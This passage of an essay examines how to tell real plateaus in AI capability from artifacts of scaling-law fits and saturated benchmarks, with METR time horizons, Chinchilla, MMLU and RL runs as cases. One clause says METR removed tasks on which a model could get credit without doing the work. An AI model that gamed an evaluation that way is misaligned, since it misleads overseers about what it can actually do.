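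The forum post *METR Time Horizons* offers a partial mechanism of this kind. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months and suggests that reinforcement learning is responsible. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their compute, but they can't once it uses a large share. The author therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but allowed that AI assistance with research might speed it up instead. The argument gives a reason for a slowdown and a rough date, which METR's chart alone could not. But it predicts a return to doubling every seven months, not a ceiling. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

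### How long an unexplained trend should last

Early data are no better at showing that growth will continue. The two curves in the first table start from the same exponential, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that K is infinite, with no more evidence than someone who assumes it is 16 hours. Extending the trend would eventually have failed for the world airspeed record, which, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

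Lindy's law is the rule that an unexplained trend should last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends it with the example of someone who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour seems very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

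The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is a years old and will last T years in total. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if that fraction is no greater than a/(a + s), so

P(at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

The probability that a trend lasts at least as long again as it already has (s = a) is one half. A trend that began in 2019 and is now seven years old has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, so its chance of ending sooner is 2/9, or the 22 percent that Alexander gives.

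The rule gives no useful estimate of a ceiling, even when its assumptions hold. Its median forecast is that the trend will last seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the formula's mean is infinite because very long durations remain too likely. The central 95 percent range for the trend's remaining duration runs from about two months to 273 years, or from one thirty-ninth of its current age to 39 times that age. At four months per doubling, time horizons would grow by a factor of 64 in two more years and about two million in seven.

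Those assumptions are doubtful for AI because people tend to examine trends when growth has become spectacular or seems to be faltering, rather than at random moments. Either condition could make the present an unusual point in the trend.

An earlier starting date makes an early end less likely. Alexander mentions that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and counting from then would lower the chance of an end within two years to 18 percent.

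The rule also doesn't predict how the trend will end. Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up, as METR's trend did in 2024. The 22 percent therefore includes the chance of faster growth and of growth that slows without stopping, so the chance of a plateau must be lower.

The strongest objection is that forecasters do know something about AI progress, since they can estimate how many chips companies will buy and what further scaling would cost. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, estimates that scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. That expense is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the age of the trend. Alexander agrees that a good model of the process should override the rule.

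Alexander also lists the United Nations' repeated predictions that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. These failed forecasts show that a trend can outlast many predictions of its end, but Alexander chose them because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of progress or explain why the trend's age is not the right default for predicting how long it will last. The same demand applies to anyone who says AI will reach that level because the trend points there.

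## How scaling fits are tested, and whether controlled experiments do better

Researchers test fitted scaling curves in five main ways, some of which are much more informative about a ceiling than others. Controlled experiments, in which one team trains all the models and varies little except scale, allow the strictest tests. They avoid most of the problems of comparing different companies' systems, but estimating a ceiling still requires data from close to it.

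### What each test can detect

| Test | Mistake it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the fit on the data used | a clearly wrong shape | everything beyond the data |
| Hold out the largest models | a bend just past the fitted range | bends further out |
| Hold out later models | a trend tied to one period's recipes | recipes nobody has invented yet |
| Hold out a family | a curve that suits only the families used | families unlike any in the data |
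| Train new models to check a forecast | a formula chosen to suit known results | scales and recipes beyond the new models |

The weakest evidence for a scaling formula is a close match to the data it was fitted to. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 language models at Apple and compared formulas for predicting test accuracy from training compute. On the smaller models used for fitting, a flexible formula with an adjustable bend had a typical error of 0.7 percentage points, against 1.1 for a simpler one. On larger models left out of the fit, the flexible formula did worse, with an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5 for the simpler one.

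The simpler formula is

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100 percent. The held-out models used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

Two invented curves show whether a test at that distance could detect a ceiling. One follows the formula and approaches 100 percent. The other has the same form but is multiplied by 0.9, so it can never pass 90 percent. Their constants are chosen so that both give 50 percent for the largest model in the fit and 25 percent for a model with a tenth of its compute.

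| Compute, relative to the largest model in the fit | Curve approaching 100% | Curve approaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6.7 | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| 100 | 84% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 88% |

Within the fitted range, the curves always differ by less than one point, so a good fit there cannot show where the ceiling is. At 6.7 times the compute they differ by 1.5 points, which is the average error of the real forecasts, so a successful prediction would support both curves about equally. A score of 93 percent would refute the lower curve, but no score in the sixties could confirm it. A prediction can test a ceiling only if it reaches far enough beyond the fitted range for the rival curves to separate.

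Pooled fits have passed several holdout tests, though mostly with curves whose upper limit the researchers had largely fixed in advance. Training a new model is a stricter test because nobody can adjust the formula to suit the result. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with Chinchilla, after predicting that the compute used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher would produce a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, more than 7 points above Gopher. This was good evidence for their advice on dividing compute between size and data, but it did not test their estimate of E, the lowest loss their formula allows, which turned out to be wrong.

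### Two estimates of the lowest possible loss

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 but gave no interval. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure. They refitted the same formula and got E = 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, or a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88. The earlier estimate is well outside that interval (p = 2.6 × 10^-6).

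The original team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which led the fitting program to stop before it found the best values. The same mistake made their uncertainty look tiny. They gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered data from the paper and got an interval more than forty times as wide.

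The two formulas give similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 with the published constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones. But the first puts Chinchilla 0.25 above the loss floor, and the second only 0.16. An error too small to notice in a forecast of the next model's loss can therefore change the estimated distance to the floor by more than a third. The corrected estimate is also uncertain by about 0.06 either way, which is large relative to 0.16. This uncertainty remains even though the data are unusually good, with hundreds of runs by one developer and known compute.

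Over a limited range, a steep curve approaching a high floor looks much like a shallow curve approaching a low one, so a fit can trade the height of the floor against the steepness of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the exponent, which sets the steepness, changed by nearly a factor of two.

One sensible response is to treat E as a range. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The lowest loss among its reference models was 0.638, from Kimi-K2-Base. The paper repeats its calculations with E set to each value. The upper value is a much firmer bound, because the floor can't be higher than a loss that a model has already reached on the same text. This range leaves room to reduce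 the best loss by 0 to 7 percent.

### Why a floor on loss is not a limit on ability

Even an exact value of E would not be a ceiling on what models can do. Hoffmann and colleagues define E as the loss of an ideal predictor on one distribution of text, and some texts are more predictable than others. Chinchilla's own loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems. On a record of fair coin tosses, even the most intelligent predictor could not get below one bit per toss.

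An ideal predictor could also need extraordinary abilities. If the text included long numbers followed by their prime factors, a predictor would have to factor the numbers to reach the lowest possible loss, E. Such passages might be so rare that a model could come within one percent of E without being able to factor anything, so an average loss near E wouldn't show that a model had the hardest skills.

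Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability, as it did for the three Claude Sonnet models, whose pretraining losses were nearly equal. E is best thought of as the loss equivalent of the maximum score on a test, since it limits how well a model can do on a particular text.

### How accurate a useful scaling law is

Choshen and colleagues tested fits within single families by holding out the largest models and predicting their loss. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. They don't expect much better, because retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5 percent. A law with an error as high as 20 percent can still help a developer choose between designs, since published design changes tend to shift loss by 4 to 50 percent.

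A four percent error is small enough for planning but too large for finding a floor, because four percent of Chinchilla's loss is about 0.08, or half of the remaining 0.16.

Another forecast was that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one, which amounts to an immediate plateau. It was wrong by about 18 percent on average, so even a mediocre scaling law is usually more accurate than assuming that progress within a model family has stopped.

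Their practical advice is mostly about avoiding bad luck:

- Train at least five models, which can be small. One unlucky run can spoil a fit, and cross-validation didn't reveal which run was at fault.
- Use the losses recorded throughout training as well as the final ones, but drop the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this cut errors from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10.
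- If the budget allows, train the target model itself for about 30 percent of its run and extrapolate from that.

Borrowing constants from other model families is riskier. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from earlier work and estimated only the rest from the new family. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent from the training records of 1-billion-parameter models. For OPT, their prediction for a 175-billion-parameter model was off by 15 percent when they started from 30 billion parameters, 25 percent from 13 billion and 37 percent from 8.7 billion. Forecasts of capability ceilings usually extrapolate further than any of these.

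### When every model has the same ratio of data to size

Following Chinchilla, many teams train every model on about 20 tokens per parameter. That may be a good way to train a model, but Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that it is a poor way to estimate a scaling law. If the number of tokens D is always k times the number of parameters N, the formula becomes

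L = E + A/N^a + B/(kN)^b

The exponents a and b tend to be close (0.34 and 0.28 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit), so the penalties for limited model size and limited training data shrink at nearly the same rate. The measurements then show the total penalty but very little about how much each contributes.

Suppose the exponents for model size and data are both 0.35. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, one law gives a size penalty of 0.3 and a data penalty of 0.3, while another gives 0.5 and 0.1. The two laws agree for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times as much data for the same model, the first law gives a total penalty of 0.43 and the second 0.54. With unlimited data, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.5. A claim that models of a certain size will stop improving however much text they get depends on how the penalty is split between size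 and data, so a study that trained models at only one ratio of tokens to parameters can't support it.

The fit is ill-conditioned, as the early epidemic forecasts were. Kricheli and colleagues prove that a standard measure of ill-conditioning grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples the measure.

They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, using two designs. The narrow design used twelve ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5, and the wide design combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data. The narrow design's fit explained more of the variation in its own data (98.5 percent, against 95.3 for the wide design) but less in new models (83.7 percent, against 93.2).

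E itself is less affected, because even with one ratio an analyst can merge the two penalties into a single term and still estimate the floor. But a wide spread of ratios doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate. One of the wider fits put E at zero, which is impossible for natural text. The benefit of spreading the ratios is also unproven for larger models. In public data from other teams, which include much larger models, more varied sets of runs did better in only about half of the comparisons at the paper's usual threshold. A narrow spread of ratios also doesn't explain the mistake in Hoffmann and colleagues' E, since their runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341 and pass the paper's test.

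### Asymptotes in reinforcement-learning runs

The best evidence that a fitted asymptote can be right comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores closely followed its extension. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the scores up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat differences under 0.02 as noise.

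This test bears on a ceiling because the success rate levelled off near 0.65, close to the fitted asymptote of 0.645. At the estimated steepness, each doubling of compute late in the run closes about 70 percent of the remaining gap to the asymptote, so the second half of the run tested the plateau.

The choice of formula still mattered a lot. A power law with a free upper limit gave an asymptote of 1.0 when fitted to the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours. It gave the right asymptote only when fitted to the high-compute part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from either starting point. This success is somewhat less impressive because the fitting program tried only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. But 0.645 is well inside that range, and the sigmoid's forecast was right. Without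 the second half of the run, an analyst would have had much less reason to prefer the sigmoid.

Different recipes reached different limits. The precision fix for the final layer raised the limit, and so did a different rule for turning rewards into updates. The team then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time. Nearly all of these variants ended within 0.02 of each other and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even removing the precision fix from the combined recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The components seem to substitute for one another, so adding up their separate effects does not predict the limit of a new combination.

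Longer answers and larger batches also raised the asymptote. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. Someone who followed only the outside benchmarks would have missed that the model was still learning.

The asymptote also depends on earlier training. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines the ceiling for reinforcement learning as a function of how much fine-tuning on worked examples came first.

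Most teams can't afford to train until the curve flattens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that the sigmoid's ceiling can't be identified reliably without runs that long, and fits a straight line in log compute to most of its models. It fits the sigmoid only to models with 20 million parameters, the one size with enough data. Cheng and colleagues, whose sigmoid and straight line fitted about equally well, likewise warn that their fitted asymptotes "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

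A formula can also forecast accurately without holding everywhere. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) treats checking predictions as the most important part of scaling-law research. Its fitted laws were accurate in the game environment Craftax, but the best performance for each amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

### Why two studies disagree about predicting test scores

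Researchers also disagree about whether controlled experiments can predict scores on ordinary benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39 percent of 46 tasks. Later in 2025, Krajewski and colleagues argued that a direct fit predicts such scores well. Across their 12 benchmarks, the error on held-out models ranged from 0.5 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

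Part of the disagreement is about which relationship to fit. Lourie and colleagues looked at how scores depend on the loss measured on a sample of text. Krajewski and colleagues predict accuracy directly from compute. When they instead predicted the loss first and then accuracy from the loss, the average error rose from 1.5 points to between 4.4 and 4.7, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

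The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which models look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code.

The studies also use different standards. Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable if its scores follow a nearly straight line against a transformed measure of loss, so a task on which scores stay low and then shoot up counts as a failure. Krajewski and colleagues use a formula that can take an S shape, so it might fit some of these tasks. They also chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept the data mixture fixed, and dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. This last step removes the flat early stretch that makes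 many tasks look unpredictable.

When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, and only 8 of the 12 benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance. The formula fitted those eight well. Together, the two studies suggest that scores are often predictable once models are clearly better than chance and the recipe stays fixed, but that many combinations of task and training data don't meet those conditions. Krajewski and colleagues state similar limits, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods could raise the 39 percent.

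Neither study estimates a ceiling on ability. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main fits that accuracy approaches 100 percent, and offer a version with a lower maximum to allow for ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. Lourie and colleagues give an example of a controlled study producing a misleading flat line. One set of models, which covered only a narrow range of losses, showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. A clearer trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range.

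## Whether the limit lies in the test rather than the system

Even in a well-controlled experiment, scores can level off because the models already answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers call a test *saturated* when it can no longer separate the leading models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A plateau is therefore evidence of a limit on ability only if a better system could still score higher on the test.

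### Steady progress on a bounded test

Suppose a developer releases five models, each one unit of ability better than the last, and tests them on questions that are all equally hard. The chance of a right answer rises with ability along a logistic curve. The first model's ability equals the difficulty of the questions, so it scores 50 percent. The others score 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent, with the gains shrinking as they usually do near the maximum score.

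Converting the scores to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, makes the steps equal again. The last two columns show the effect of a faulty answer key that counts 6 percent of the questions as wrong whatever the model answers.

| Ability above difficulty | Score, sound test | Log odds | Score, 6% faulty | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 47% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 69% | 0.8 |
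| 2 | 88% | 2 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 90% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 | 92% | 2.5 |

The log odds also level off on the faulty test. They can never exceed 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 94 percent. An analyst who expected the conversion to log odds to remove any artificial plateau would therefore mistake this one for a real limit.

The analyst could divide each score by 0.94 before converting it, but this requires knowing the share of faulty questions very accurately. If the analyst estimated the share at 5 percent, the best model's ability would come out as 3.5 instead of 4, and an estimate of 7 percent would give 4.9.

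Faulty questions limit how high a model can score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 of its questions by hand, 100 from each of 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error, and in virology they found errors in 57 percent of those they checked. A model that answered every sound question correctly and was marked wrong on every faulty one would score about 93.5 percent. The true maximum may be somewhat higher, because some errors are only unclear wording and a model can still pick the expected answer.

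Leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent on MMLU since 2024, according to Understanding AI, which suggests that the differences could be random noise. Sampling error is probably too small to explain them, since the margin of error on about 14,000 questions is only about half a point. Small differences in prompts or in how the software extracts answers could matter more. The audit gives reason to expect scores to stop at about the top of that range.

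### When nothing is left to get wrong

Log odds also fail on a perfect test when a model answers every question correctly. The log odds are then infinite, and the data show only that the model's ability is well above the difficulty of the questions.

Log odds become very sensitive to individual answers before a system reaches a perfect score. On a test with 200 questions, going from 100 right answers to 101 raises the log odds by 0.02, while going from 198 to 199 raises them by 0.7. One lucky guess near the top therefore raises the log odds about as much as 35 more right answers in the middle.

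Even the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, couldn't place a model that failed no question on any of them.

### How METR's task suite filled up

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the length of its tasks does. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it estimated that only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and that none would take over 30. This is why METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

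This kind of saturation makes the estimates less precise, whereas it makes accuracy level off. METR, for example, reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". If an analyst plotted that result as 16, and did the same for the next three models, the chart would show a plateau caused entirely by the task suite.

METR had anticipated this problem and, in January 2026, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated.

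In the same revision, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. These changes affected both individual scores and the measured rate of progress. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the set of models also differed slightly. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

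### Why the choice of curve began to matter

To locate a 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time. If the model succeeds more than half the time on nearly all the long tasks, the horizon depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls beyond them. Suppose a model succeeds on 73 percent of eight-hour tasks, which is a log odds of 1. The horizon is 16 hours if each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by 1, and 32 hours if each doubling lowers them by 0.5.

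Results on very short tasks help set the slope of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the surprising failures on easy tasks, the curve became steeper and reached 50 percent success at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

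The mistake METR corrected that month had worked in a similar way. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, by up to 20 percent for recent models.

Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to such choices because it was closest to the suite's upper limit. Using only the private tasks cut its estimate by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models moved by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. METR found no sign that it had memorized them.

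The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The March analysis found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest have likely been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowered those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

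The alternative estimates usually stayed inside the published intervals. METR still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and a better curve can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

A test can also distort the apparent speed of progress well below its maximum. METR's calculation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line and found in October 2026 that this is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

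Their fit predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95 percent interval. A model with a horizon of 15 minutes was only slightly more likely than one with a horizon of 4 minutes to succeed at tasks of any given length.

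An invented example shows how this can affect a trend. Ability rises by one unit every four months. Each unit normally doubles the length of task a system can complete, but tasks between 2 and 32 minutes are so similar in difficulty that a single unit covers the whole range. Beyond about four hours, difficulty rises faster with length, and each doubling takes three units.

| Month | Ability | Time horizon | Growth over four months |
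|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 minute | |
| 4 | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 times |
| 8 | 3 | 32 minutes | 16 times |
| 12 | 4 | 64 minutes | 2 times |
| 16 | 5 | 2.1 hours | 2 times |
| 20 | 6 | 4.3 hours | 2 times |
| 24 | 7 | 5.4 hours | 1.26 times |
| 28 | 8 | 6.8 hours | 1.26 times |

An observer in month 8 would probably report a breakthrough, and one in month 28 would report a slowdown and might fit a sigmoid to it, although neither a breakthrough nor a slowdown occurred in the models themselves.

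The flat stretch in the example is like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, but the steep stretch is hypothetical. They point out that nobody knows whether tasks longer than those in the current suite will follow the same line. Difficulty might rise unusually fast or slowly with length, and checks that assume a straight line would miss this.

The flat stretch is hard to see in METR's published chart because METR fits a straight line through tasks of all lengths, so a local kink has little influence on a model's overall position. This probably explains why Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled estimates of ability looked almost identical to METR's horizons. In effect, the chart is closer to a plot of ability than to a plot of the task lengths at which models actually succeed half the time. That makes it more useful for judging whether progress is slowing, but less useful for judging what a model with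 a ten-minute horizon can do.

### Judging how models solve easy tasks

Two models that solve every task may solve them differently. One might go straight to the fault in a program while the other tries six wrong fixes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, also from October 2026, tests whether such differences can predict how well models do on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation with old results. For each half-year, they took the three best models from the previous half-year and treated every question that all three had solved as saturated. They then tried to predict the newer models' ability on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of correct answers to the saturated ones. The main test covered 16 models in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

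The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable system. Its mean squared error was 0.26, about 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline using saturated scores alone. The other methods did much worse:

- predicting from simple features such as transcript length had an error of 0.86
- numerical representations of the text and scores for single transcripts both had errors of 1.01

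None of these was significantly better than the baseline on the paper's main statistical test.

The factor of 5.3 is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline assumed no progress. It gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A baseline that added the usual half-year's improvement would have been harder to beat.

The method also depends on access to the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the transcripts, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Developers of closed models don't consistently release this reasoning, so the main tests of reasoning models relied mostly on open ones.

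When tested on ten earlier periods in mathematics and science, comparing transcripts failed to beat the baseline in four. When calibrated on models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so someone relying on it at the time could have mistaken a major advance for a slowdown. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* makes a good case that saturated tests still contain useful information, but the method is least reliable when training methods change, which is when forecasters most need it.

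### Telling a test limit from a system limit

The most direct check is to give the same models harder questions. While MMLU scores stayed between 88 and 93 percent, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of academic knowledge, rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent in spring 2026. Models were therefore still getting better at answering academic questions during the MMLU plateau.

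Similarly, after Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for METR's November 2026 update, time horizons continued to grow past the point where the old suite had become unreliable.

Raising the required success rate is an easier way to make a test more demanding. Marcus notes that METR's suite had plenty of room left to measure Mythos Preview at 80 percent success, and more at 95 percent. But METR says that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be especially sensitive to broken ones. If 2 percent of short tasks have faulty scoring, even a perfect system can't reach 99 percent.

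A second check is to look at other measures of the same systems. Marcus reports that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its jump on METR's chart may partly reflect the kind of task METR uses. Conversely, METR's old suite ran out of hard tasks during the year to October 2026, but The Indian Express reported that an index of this type for Anthropic's models rose faster that year. Two measures count as separate evidence only if they don't share most of their questions.

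Comparing models that perform differently on other tests can also show whether this test is the limit. If one model is clearly stronger on harder tests but both score 92 percent here, this test probably can no longer distinguish models at that level. If the stronger model keeps a small but repeatable lead, the test still distinguishes them somewhat. Questions that every strong model fails should be checked for faults. If experts confirm that the questions are sound and people can solve them, continued failure by several generations of models would be evidence of a limit in the models, at least under the training methods used.

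The November update contains two possible examples. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that software can't easily check.

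So far, though, this weakness has been measured at only one time, which can't show a plateau. A count of useful evaluations also misses early progress, because it stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough. To tell whether progress on this task had stopped, METR would need a finer scale, such as ratings of each design's quality, and results from several generations of models.
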